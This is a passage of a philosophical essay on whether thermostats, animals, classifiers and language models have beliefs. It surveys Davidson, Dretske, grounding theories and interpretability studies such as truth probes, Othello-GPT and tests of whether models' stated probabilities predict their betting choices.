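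In an intermediate sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it can ascribe mental states to itself or others. Some primates seem to keep track of what their rivals can see. For instance, they go for food only when a dominant animal can't see it. Ascribing beliefs in particular may require language, but Roskies finds no good reason to think that every believer can do it. Thinking about one's beliefs seems to require having some beliefs first. She concludes that Davidson's premises all look true only if "having the concept of belief" means different things in different premises, in which case his conclusion doesn't follow.

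Her objection is strong, but the infant experiments don't quite establish what she needs. An infant may look longer because the scene doesn't match what she expected, without thinking that her expectation was wrong. Engineers can build a simple device that flashes a light when a sensor reading differs from a prediction, and nobody would say it has a concept of truth. A follower of Davidson could insist that real surprise requires more. But the more surprise requires, the less plausible it is that a dog must be capable of it to believe that a bone is under a tree.

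Davidson's argument rules out beliefs in dogs, thermostats and chess programs that only play chess, but it gives no reason to rule them out in a machine with language. It doesn't show that a chatbot has beliefs either, since its conclusion is only that belief requires language. Davidson also thought that language was sufficient for belief, according to Roskies, but by "language" he meant the ability to express one's thoughts and understand other people's. A critic of chatbots will deny that producing fluent text amounts to this.

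Triangulation also requires something in the world that both speakers respond to. A chatbot that receives only text can discuss lions with a person, but they never look at the same lion. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan makes a related point without relying on Davidson's theory. He denies that a bare language model has beliefs in the full sense, because it cannot check what it says against the world and revise it. This objection is weaker for a system that has a camera or can run a program and see whether it works.

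### Comparing the verdicts

| Account | Thermostat | Chess program | Dog | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner representation with the right role | No | Perhaps, about the position on the board | Yes, if its brain contains suitable states | It depends on what is inside the network |
| Pattern of dispositions, including conscious ones | No | No, or only a trace | Largely, if it is conscious | At best an in-between case, unless it is conscious |
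| Best predicted as a believer | No, if a physical explanation does as well | Yes, about chess | Yes | Yes, where its behaviour is steady enough |
| Subject to a norm of truth | No | Probably not | Yes, unless believers must understand the norm | No, according to Hernandez Flowerman |
| Grasps that it could be wrong (Davidson) | No | No | No | Only if it really has language |

Davidson's account looks the least plausible, because it denies beliefs to dogs and perhaps to infants on the basis of a premise that Roskies gives good reason to doubt. Block's machine counts against judging by behaviour alone, and Schwitzgebel's comparison with personality counts against demanding a particular inner structure. A reasonable compromise is to require flexible behaviour that depends on suitable inner states, which need not resemble those in a human brain. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a similarly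 modest attitude. It notes that people ascribe beliefs to animals without assuming that the animals' mental states are exactly like their own, and suggests that the same could hold for language models.

Premise 3 remains plausible under this compromise, but "own" must be read weakly enough to include the dog, which can't describe any standard for its beliefs. On that reading, premise 3 excludes machines only when combined with the strong form of premise 2.

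### Belief without the commitment

Some philosophers have introduced new terms so that people can discuss what machines will do without first settling what belief is. Schwitzgebel uses "belief\*" to mean belief without any commitment to consciousness. A system believes\* something if it has the right behavioural tendencies and inner tendencies that can be defined by their effects on behaviour.

To believe\* that Paris is the capital of France, a language model must consistently say so when asked and often use the fact when it is relevant to another question. It should rarely deny the fact or claim not to know it. It should usually draw obvious conclusions from the fact when they matter to its answer, and all these tendencies should be fairly stable until it receives evidence to the contrary. Schwitzgebel leaves these conditions vague on purpose, just as the conditions for being an extravert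 are vague.

He thought the models of early 2025 met them for common knowledge such as the capital of France, but not in general. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. It would be odd to say that the model believed\* either answer. Later models may well answer this question consistently, but the same test would apply to them.

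Schwitzgebel expects the word to be most useful for robots. Suppose a nurse's assistant robot left some pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody has since moved them. When the robot goes to get them, it finds the drawer empty and asks whether anyone has moved the pills. The natural explanation is that it believed they were there. He predicts that people will soon stop pronouncing the asterisk, and that "believe" will gradually change its meaning.

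Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, which is how interpretationists define belief itself. Chalmers takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat's size.

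Congdon accepts that the term "quasi-belief" is useful but objects that it avoids the interesting question. It applies to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, as well as to current models, though the two seem to differ in kind. He also objects that if a user tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, so they look more like predictions about a particular conversation than like states of mind. This is a reason to be careful when deciding which quasi-beliefs a model has, but it is not decisive. An actor playing a flat-earther also says that the earth is flat, and his audience can find out what he believes by seeing what he does after the play. To find out what a model quasi-believes, one would have to look for tendencies that stay the same whichever part it plays.

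These terms settle some disputes. Two programmers can agree that a chatbot quasi-believes it is writing code for Linux, and correct its instructions, even if one of them thinks no machine could believe anything. But a defender of the tool argument can accept every such description. Under Schwitzgebel's conditions for language models, whether a chatbot's output counts as affirming or denying something depends on how people would naturally read it, so the content of its beliefs\* may still come entirely from its readers. The robot's search for the pills is harder to explain this way, because the robot would roll to the same drawer even if nobody could read what it printed.

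## Whether learning gives a machine meanings of its own

The robot that goes to the drawer for pills seems to have a state that is about the pills. But if an engineer wired that state to the robot's wheels, a defender of premise 2 can reply that the state is about pills only because she built it to be. Dretske came to think this reply fails for a state that gets its role from learning. He developed this view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), three years after arguing that the symbols in computers meant nothing to the computers.

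### The bird and the red pellets

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. At first the bird pecks at all sorts of things. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever a red pellet is in view, but the state does not yet control what the bird does. When the bird happens to peck a red pellet, it gets something good to eat, and this strengthens the link between the state and pecking. Eventually the state makes the bird peck. Dretske's theory picks out three facts about this process:

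1. An inner state of the bird is correlated with something in its surroundings, here red pellets.
2. The bird learns to do something, here to peck, when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Dretske held that the state then represents red pellets, and that being in it is an elementary way of believing that a red pellet is there.

A correlation alone would not give the bird's state a meaning. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives the example of a tree whose fifth ring is unusually wide. The ring indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year, but it has no function, so it would not have failed at anything if a disease had widened it. Learning gives the bird's state a historical function, which is what a part is for as fixed by the selection or learning that shaped it. The state now controls pecking because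 it indicated red pellets, so its function is to indicate them. If the bird later pecks at a red bead, the state has failed at that function and misrepresents the bead, whether or not anyone interprets the bird.

Dretske also distinguished two ways of explaining behaviour. Suppose a friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm afternoon. The triggering cause is the heat, which bent a strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit and starting the motor. The structuring cause is the reason the thermostat controls the garage door at all. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. In the bird, the sight of a pellet triggers a peck, but the structuring cause is the state's past correlation with red pellets. So what the state indicates helps to explain what the bird does. This answers Dretske's complaint about calculators, that the meanings people assign to the symbols make no difference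 to how the machine handles them.

Lockery and Stich compared Dretske's theory with what biologists knew about a sea slug, *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon. Researchers paired the activity of one touch-sensitive nerve cell with a shock to the tail. Afterwards the slug responded more strongly to that cell than to a similar one they had not paired with shocks. The learning strengthened an existing connection, and Lockery and Stich argue that this is enough for Dretske, because his theory concerns only why that connection grew stronger rather than another. Training a neural network also strengthens or weakens existing connections, so the theory appears to apply to it too.

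### Why an engineer's wiring does not count

An engineer connects a thermostat's metal strip to the heating because the strip bends with the temperature. So the strip's correlation with temperature helps explain why it controls the heating, as in the bird's case. For Dretske, the difference is that in the thermostat's case this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals. His rule that a recipe for thought can't include anyone's attitudes applies to functions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that a theory of original meaning would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on somebody's intentions.

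The two cases also differ in whether a false belief could have produced the connection. If the engineer had falsely believed that the strip bent with temperature when it actually responded to damp, she would still have connected it to the heating. In the bird, no belief can take the place of the correlation. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, the pecks it caused would not have brought food, and the link would not have formed.

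Dennett objected in 1991 that it is unclear why the link has to come from learning instead of evolution or design. The quickest reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise qualify. Butlin gives the example of the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so some state of the plant must track the season. He finds this reply unsatisfying and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that went into its original form. A bird can switch to blue pellets if the red ones stop being good to eat, but the plant cannot learn to change colour at a different time.

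This helps to show why the gilia is not an agent, but it leaves open whether evolution can give content to a state. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan, who share Dretske's general approach, hold that it can. If a pattern of brain activity helped ancestral frogs catch flies by carrying information about flies, they see no reason to deny that it represents flies in frogs today. Dennett therefore seems right about evolution but is less convincing about design, where the content can come from the designer.

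According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence requires learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin notes that Dretske had already mentioned learning in neural networks in his 1988 book. The spam neuron is a simple counterexample to the claim about artificial things. A programmer made it, but its weight of 0.5 on "prize" came from the labeled messages it received.

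Dretske's defenders could reply that people supplied the labels, so the neuron's weights still depend on human judgement. But people also decide which behaviour to reward when they train laboratory animals. In one of Dretske's main examples, a rat learns to press a lever when a light comes on because an experimenter has arranged for food to follow. If the rat's states don't belong to the experimenter who planned its training, the same reasoning applies to the neuron and the people who supplied its labels.

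A more serious difficulty is that the neuron meets Dretske's conditions for belief too easily. Its input for "prize" was correlated with spam and gained control of the output because of that correlation. On Dretske's theory, then, the neuron seems to have an elementary belief that a message is spam, though the equivalent hand-written filter has none. Lockery and Stich give another reason to doubt that Dretske's representations are ordinary beliefs. A man may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell diamonds from fakes, so his belief is more specific than anything he can detect. Dretske's theory is more plausible as an account of how a state gets content, which is all premise 2 concerns.

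### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical copy of him. *What really lives in the swamp*, a paper on such thought experiments, describes a creature who would think he had been sitting in a seminar room a moment ago and could give thoughtful answers about whether to change careers. But he has never learned anything and has no ancestors. If content requires a history of learning or selection, his thoughts are not about anything, which seems absurd.

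Millikan replied that representation is a natural grouping that scientists study, and that the members of such a grouping must be alike for a reason. People and birds have similar representational abilities because of how they evolved. The duplicate resembles people only because a philosopher described him that way, so he isn't a representing creature, just as he isn't a member of the human species.

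*What really lives in the swamp* accepts this reply as far as it goes, but proposes a different use for the duplicate. Suppose a physics student thinks quantum mechanics works only if a conscious observer is present. Her teacher might ask her to imagine a laboratory that appears by chance in a universe without consciousness. The theory would explain the results there exactly as it does here, so consciousness contributes nothing to the explanation. The duplicate can test in the same way whether cognitive science needs history. Cognitive science can probably explain what he will do next without it, but needs it to explain why his states are connected as they are, and in his case the only answer is chance.

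The duplicate is a problem for anyone who thinks that content always requires a history, but he doesn't help a defender of the tool argument. The strong form of premise 2 is false if learning is even one source of content besides people. And if the duplicate does have thoughts about seminars, then content can exist without a history or an interpreter, which is an even stronger objection to premise 2.

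A company can copy a trained network onto a thousand computers in an afternoon, so duplicates are common among machines. These copies differ from the creature in the swamp because each has its weights as a result of the original's training, much as a frog has its brain because of what helped its ancestors. The machine equivalent of the swamp creature would be a working network produced by chance by a random number generator.

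### Which feature the bird learned

The most important objection for machines is that learning doesn't seem to settle exactly what a state represents. Suppose the bird was in its red-pellet state 100 times during learning, and pecked each time. It found a fresh red pellet 80 times, a stale red pellet 10 times and a red bead 10 times. Only the fresh pellets were rewarding.

| What the state might represent | Present when the state occurred | Pecks at such things that were rewarded | Is the bird wrong about a bead? | Is it wrong about a stale pellet? |
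|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small red thing | 100 out of 100 | 80 out of 100 | No | No |
| A red pellet | 90 out of 100 | 80 out of 90 | Yes | No |
| A fresh red pellet | 80 out of 100 | 80 out of 80 | Yes | Yes |

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that this leaves Dretske with a dilemma. In early work, Dretske required a perfect correlation, so the state could represent only small red things, because nothing else in the table was present every time. The content is then definite, but the bird can't be wrong about a bead. It could be wrong only in surroundings unlike those in which it learned, for example if a red lamp made a green pellet look red. Buckner objects that animals often make errors while still learning. Dretske later allowed weaker correlations, which make such errors possible. But then all three features qualify, and the rewards don't determine which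 one the state represents, since each feature was correlated with reward to some degree.

Dretske answered that the state represents the feature that explains why it gained control. Lockery and Stich test this on one of his own examples. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies, many of which taste foul, and then also avoid viceroys, which look similar but in the example are harmless. The birds learned only from the foul-tasting monarchs, so on Dretske's answer their state should represent just those. Lockery and Stich reply that a rat that presses a lever when a light flashes may get food only some of the time. By the same reasoning, its state would represent only the flashes that led to food, when surely it represents the light. The rat can't tell those flashes from the others, but the bird can't tell monarchs from viceroys either. If the bird's state represents whatever sets it off, the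 bird never has a false belief. Dretske admitted, in a sentence that Buckner quotes, that one can "always exonerate" a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

Lockery and Stich are right that the bird's history doesn't single out one content, but it does rule out a great many. The state doesn't represent blue things on any of the three readings in the table, and on all of them it is wrong if a blow to the head produces it when nothing red is there. So the bird has a standard of its own, although the standard is vague.

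### Correction in the future

Buckner's solution is to look at where learning is heading rather than at its history. Some animals predict what they will perceive, notice when the prediction fails, and adjust. On his theory, a state represents whatever this process reliably tends to make it track more closely over time.

Suppose the bird pecks a bead, expecting food, and is surprised. It starts attending to shine as well as colour, and the state then occurs less often with beads and more often with pellets. If the bird is likely to keep improving, the state already represents pellets, and the bird was wrong about the bead even before it learned to tell beads from pellets. Similarly, Buckner thinks his concept of an apple can be about apples even though he sometimes applies it to wax fruit. Because the bird can detect its own errors, the standard belongs to the bird more fully than on Dretske's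 theory.

One might worry that future events would decide what the bird thinks today. If its keeper starts coating beads with sugar next month, the bird's later corrections will lead it to sweet things instead of pellets, but this shouldn't change whether it was wrong about a bead this morning. Buckner can answer that he appeals to the most likely stable future, not to whatever actually happens. This helps, but some vagueness remains because how likely a future is depends partly on the bird's surroundings.

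Buckner allows that natural selection and simple conditioning may produce kinds of content more basic than the forward-looking kind, and that language and social life may produce a further kind. But a system that has stopped learning, and has no other way to detect or correct its errors, would have no forward-looking content.

### Text, feedback and the world

Language models learn mostly from text, which is one reason to doubt that their states are about anything other than words. A model turns each word, or part of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers. As the model learns to predict text, words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, although nobody assigned any word its numbers.

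In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such vectors could be about anything outside the text. They take the problem from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more unknown words. Philosophers call whatever connects symbols to the world "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of the word and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, the link between a state and the thing it is about.

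They set two conditions for it, which are close to Dretske's. The state must carry information about the world through suitable causal links, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Text can help a model meet the first condition because people write in response to the world. For example, more people write that Paris is the capital of France than write that Lyon is, because Paris is the capital.

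The second condition is harder to meet, since the first stage of training rewards a model only for predicting words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Suppose a model sometimes answers "Paris" and sometimes "Lyon" when asked for the capital of France. The judges prefer "Paris", and training strengthens the inner states that lead to that answer. Those states then have their role partly because Paris is the capital of France.

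If this is right, a model's states can be about the world without the model having a camera or a body. A camera alone wouldn't be enough, because it adds a causal link without guaranteeing the right history of selection. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many models now handle more than text and work inside systems that use tools, which gives them more links to the world than they had in 2023.

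Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that the theory offers only more language. He argues that the other four kinds of grounding are really concepts about grounding, and that describing conditions for a fifth adds another concept without connecting anything to the world. But a theory of grounding doesn't have to do the grounding itself, just as a description of digestion can be true of a stomach without digesting anything. The important question is whether training meets the conditions the theory describes.

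*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a different objection. Coelho Mollo and Millière decline to say whether language models understand anything or have mental states, and the paper asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, and whether the models could be just as successful without it. These are fair questions about how much the theory explains. But the limited claim is enough for the tool argument, because premise 2 is about where content comes from, not who understands it.

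The human judges are a bigger worry because they reward what they believe. If they all had the same false belief about France, training would favour the false answer. The model's state might then represent what the judges will approve instead of the facts about France, just as the bird's state might represent small red things instead of pellets. But this can't show that people supply the content, since a child's teachers also reward what they believe.

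*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests that if a model's states refer to anything, they do so because people's references left patterns in language, which training turned into stable numerical relations. The content would then come from people, as a defender of premise 2 claims, but not from people interpreting the model. A schoolgirl also learns about Napoleon mostly from other people's words, and her beliefs about him are still her own.

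### Functions that come from use

All these theories treat a network somewhat like an animal, but a network is an artifact, and people normally explain what an artifact's parts are for by citing its maker's intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, Hurshman argued in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024) that this explanation fails for the parts of an opaque neural network. Training produces those parts, and to have the relevant intentions, the engineers would need beliefs about how the parts work, which they don't have.

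The conference paper replies that people can give a part a function without knowing that the part exists. Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans could not have known this, but they wanted concrete that survived in the sea. The minerals help it survive by forming plates, so forming plates is their function.

The paper calls this kind of function a deployment function. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to this. Suppose people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, and some inner state helps by carrying information about France. Then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to do so. This is true even if training rewarded the model only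 for predicting words.

This is an ingenious defence of something close to premise 2, since it lets human purposes apply to states nobody has looked at. The paper also argues on practical grounds that researchers who study the insides of networks care about what a part contributes now, whatever its role in training, because they mostly want to predict failures and make systems more useful.

The practical argument is only partly convincing. Suppose a hospital trains a network to find pneumonia in X-rays, and most of the pictures of sick patients come from one scanner that prints a small mark in the corner. Part of the network comes to respond to the mark. A researcher can predict that the network will fail at other hospitals just by finding out what this part responds to. But to explain why the network has such a part, she needs the structuring cause, which lies in the training.

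More importantly, deployment functions don't exclude historical ones. A farmer may use a pig to find truffles for sale, and by his standard the search fails if every truffle is too small to sell. The pig's state is still about something to eat, whatever the farmer plans to do with the truffles. So even if people's purposes give a state one kind of content, it may also have another, and the strong form of premise 2 doesn't follow.

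### The panda and the gibbon

AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, is the clearest test because people would certainly say that it can get things wrong. It learned from labelled pictures, as the spam neuron learned from labelled messages. Butlin points out that some pattern of activity in the network would become correlated with pictures of pandas, and would come to produce the output "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, although Butlin denies that this makes it an agent.

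In a well-known example that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a similar classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. The researchers then change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the picture a gibbon. A simplified calculation shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose the "gibbon" score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 1 or −1. Raising every pixel that has a weight of 1 by 0.01, and lowering every other pixel by 0.01, increases the score by 100.

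change in score = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

No single pixel has changed much, but every change pushes the score the same way.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, warn against assuming that such a result is an error. They argue that an altered picture makes a network trained to detect stop signs misclassify something only if the network really was a stop sign detector. It may instead have been detecting some complicated property of the pixels that most stop signs in the training pictures had and most other things lacked. In that case, the alteration shows what the network was responding to all along. They add that two networks trained on the same pictures can classify new pictures slightly differently, so the two networks can't both be detecting exactly the same property.

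| Source of the standard | Is "gibbon" wrong for the altered panda? | Is the standard the network's own? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the printed word | Yes | No |
| Deployment function | Yes, if people use the network to name animals | No |
| Historical function | Yes, if training selected the inner state for indicating gibbons. No, if it selected it for indicating a pixel property. | Yes |
| Future correction | No such standard applies if the network has stopped learning | It would be, if the network could detect its own errors |

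People supply the standard that makes the printed label wrong. If the engineers swapped two names in the list of categories, the network would print "panda" for the altered picture without any change to its weights. Premise 2 is therefore true of the label.

It is less plausible for the inner state that produced the label. Nobody chose that state or gave it a meaning, and it leads to "gibbon" because it occurred with pictures of gibbons in training. The state might represent gibbons or only the pixel property. The first reading seems somewhat better, because the labels depended on which animal was in the picture. If the pixel property had mostly occurred with lemurs, training would not have connected the state to "gibbon". On the first reading, the state misrepresents the panda by a standard that came from training, and would do so even if nobody read the output. On the second, it is correct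 about the panda but still has content that nobody gave it. Either way, the strong form of premise 2 is probably false of trained networks.

But even if the misrepresentation is the network's own, it is not a mistake, because the network has no belief about the animal. The bird that pecks a bead gets no food and can learn from that. A classifier with fixed weights will label the same altered panda a gibbon every time, and it cannot detect the error from anything that happens afterward. Its internal state also does nothing except produce the label, much as a thermostat's strip can only close a switch.

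## Evidence on whether language models have beliefs

A language model's states may have more uses than the classifier's. If some state represents the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it could help the model answer a quiz question, plan a train journey and correct a pupil's essay. A person's belief about Paris plays a similar role. Researchers have searched for such states inside language models and tested whether the models answer questions and make choices as a believer would.

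### How a probe works

A language model processes a sentence in successive layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, usually simple program that predicts something about the sentence from the activations alone. To build a truth probe, researchers run many sentences through the model, record the activations and label each sentence true or false. They train the probe on some of the sentences and test it on the others. The probe never receives the sentences themselves, so if it labels new ones correctly, the activations must carry information that correlates with truth. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

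A probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 if the city in the sentence often appears in print near the words "capital of France", and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the sentence contains "not", and 0 otherwise. If researchers train a probe only on sentences without "not", it can learn to label a sentence true whenever the first activation is 1.

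| Sentence | First number | Second number | Truth | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 0 | True | True |
| Rome is the capital of France | −1 | 0 | False | False |
| Paris is not the capital of France | 1 | 1 | False | True |
| Rome is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | True | False |

The probe is right about every sentence without "not" and wrong about every sentence with it. Nothing in these activations stands for truth, so training on negated sentences wouldn't help a probe that only multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. It needs a positive weight on the first number to get the sentences without "not" right and a negative one to get the others right.

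Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure in real models. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had reported high accuracy for their truth probes, but the sentences they used included no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A different method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, was also unreliable with negations. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a post presenting this work, explains that people had hoped to deal with models' confident falsehoods by reading the models' beliefs directly from the inside. The failure showed that these probes had not found a general representation of truth, but the models might still have had one.

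### Four requirements for a belief-like state

After this failure, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed their four requirements for a belief-like state. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. A sentence and its negation can illustrate all four.

| Requirement | What it asks of the state |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Paris is not the capital of France" as false, and it is right about most other facts that the model should have learned. |
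| Coherence | If it gives the first sentence a probability of 0.95, it gives the negation about 0.05. Rewording either sentence makes little difference. |
| Uniformity | The method that reads it for these two sentences also works for "Seven is larger than two" and "Seven is not larger than two". |
| Use | If researchers alter it so that it marks the first sentence as false and the negation as true, the model's answers change to match. |

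Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because other properties correlate with truth. For example, most Westerners believe that Paris is the capital of France, so a probe that detected popular opinion would give the right results for both that sentence and its negation. Researchers can't easily separate truth from opinion by testing harder questions, such as whether people have free will, because there are no agreed answers. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state would give "even" and "not even" probabilities that add up to 1.

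Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four requirements for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons, since researchers would struggle to find and read a representation that took a different form for every topic. They admit that a model without it might still have beliefs in some sense. A dog's brain may well represent where a bone is and whether its owner is angry in quite different ways, but that difference alone wouldn't show that the dog lacks beliefs about one of them.

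Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that separated true from false statements about cities was different when the statements contained a negation. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain this. Their work suggests that models have one pattern that separates true sentences from false ones in general, and another that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. If so, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences could rely on the wrong pattern and fail on negations even though the model represents truth.

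To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change that state and see whether the model's behavior changes. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true, then altered the activations that seemed to register truth and checked whether the answers changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which a customer who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a record player for 50 dollars or a similar one for 75. If researchers reversed the state for "75 is bigger than 50", a model that used this state might recommend the second player "because it is cheaper". Such tests are often difficult to design, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. A liar, for example, needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest person does but says different things.

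In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four requirements to language models. They used probes with controls, both on the main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Large models distinguished true sentences from false ones well, and pushing the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. When they trained probes on varied data, the same direction worked across different subjects. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads.

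This is good evidence for belief on the representational account, which requires an inner state with the right content and role. The result on use is especially important because an accurate probe could have found something the model ignored. But moderate coherence is a weakness, since someone who is sure that Paris is the capital of France does not normally half-accept that it isn't. The study also does not address the version of the dispositional account that requires conscious experience.

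### The board inside Othello-GPT

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet five conditions taken from the leading theories of mental representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. Nobody gave it the rules or described the board, but it learned to produce mostly legal moves.

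The first condition is that internal states carry information about the world. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But a powerful enough probe might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board from that. To show that the states also had effects, as another condition requires, the researchers changed the activations for particular squares, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

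According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, representations must also affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. To argue that the model meets this condition, Goldstein and Levinstein rely on its success in new situations. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and the researchers left all games starting with one of them out of the training data. The model did just as well on those games as on the rest. It could also predict moves for arrangements of pieces that no legal game could reach.

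Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on colours to argue that the states meet the condition that relations among them mirror relations among the things they represent. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 examples that matched names of reds with the numbers computers use to specify colours. GPT-3 could work out from these examples which numbers went with blues, though it had learned only from text. The remaining condition is that some process of selection produced the states, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is such a process.

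They also report evidence on the other side. Some researchers think that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles, but it could still represent the board, since a human player who relied on hundreds of rules of thumb would still have to know where the pieces were. A stronger objection is that the board's structure doesn't determine what the model's internal states are about. Just as Haugeland's domino game matched peg solitaire, some other game could match Othello square for square, and the lists of moves would fit both equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone may not determine what the states are about, and think it has to be combined with other conditions.

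*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses "belief" in a technical sense. Suppose someone secretly switches between a fair coin and a biased one, and an observer sees only the heads and tails. After each toss, the observer can calculate the probability that each coin is in use. Statisticians call this set of probabilities a belief state. The researchers gave ordinary language models sequences from 40 processes with similar hidden states. For each sequence, they fitted simple probes to the activations at 1,000 positions and tested them on another 4,000. The probes recovered the belief states well. Where theory implied that the belief states contained more information than was needed to predict the next symbol, the probes recovered that extra information too.

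This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that models' states carry information about things the models can't observe directly. It doesn't show that the models believe anything about the hidden process, because a probe can recover information that has no effect on the output.

### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede doubt that measurements like these can identify beliefs at all. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. An electrician may believe that a cable is dead and still treat it as live while she works on it. Her acceptance that it is live resembles a belief in many ways, because it guides what she does and has to fit with the rest of her plans. But if offered a small bet, she would bet that the cable was dead.

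Acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should respond only to evidence. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because it may respond equally well to both. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which nobody could discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. They want researchers to begin with behaviour in many circumstances. For a language model, these include different prompts, tools and conversation histories.

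Friedman and Duede are right that a probe's success in one setting doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. Intervening on the state the probe finds helps less than one might expect, since changing what the electrician accepts would also change how she handles the cable. But behavioural evidence isn't enough either, because Block's machine of stored replies would talk just like a believer, and only looking inside would reveal the difference. Friedman and Duede accept that research on the insides of models has value, and their criticism is best taken as a reason to combine that research with better behavioural tests.

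### Do stated beliefs predict choices?

If someone thinks there is a 25% chance of rain, other people can predict which bets on rain she will take. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether language models are predictable in the same way. In one task, the models judged whether a patient might have chronic kidney disease, based on details such as age, weight and smoking. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others offered bets that lost 1 point if the patient didn't have the disease.

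| Points won if the patient has the disease | Probability at which the bet breaks even | Sensible choice for someone who thinks the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | Decline |
| 4 | 20% | Accept |
| 9 | 10% | Accept |
| 19 | 5% | Accept |

A bet that wins r points breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1). At 25%, the bet that wins 4 points has an expected gain of a quarter of a point:

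0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25

Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choices in two other ways. In some prompts, they told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was above a given threshold. In others, they told it that missing a case was a given number of times worse than screening a healthy patient. Including a plain request for a decision, there were 13 yes-or-no prompts for each case. In three more, they asked how likely the disease was, which brought the total to 16. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: disease screening, Werewolf (a party game in which players try to identify hidden enemies), and predicting the results of social-science experiments.

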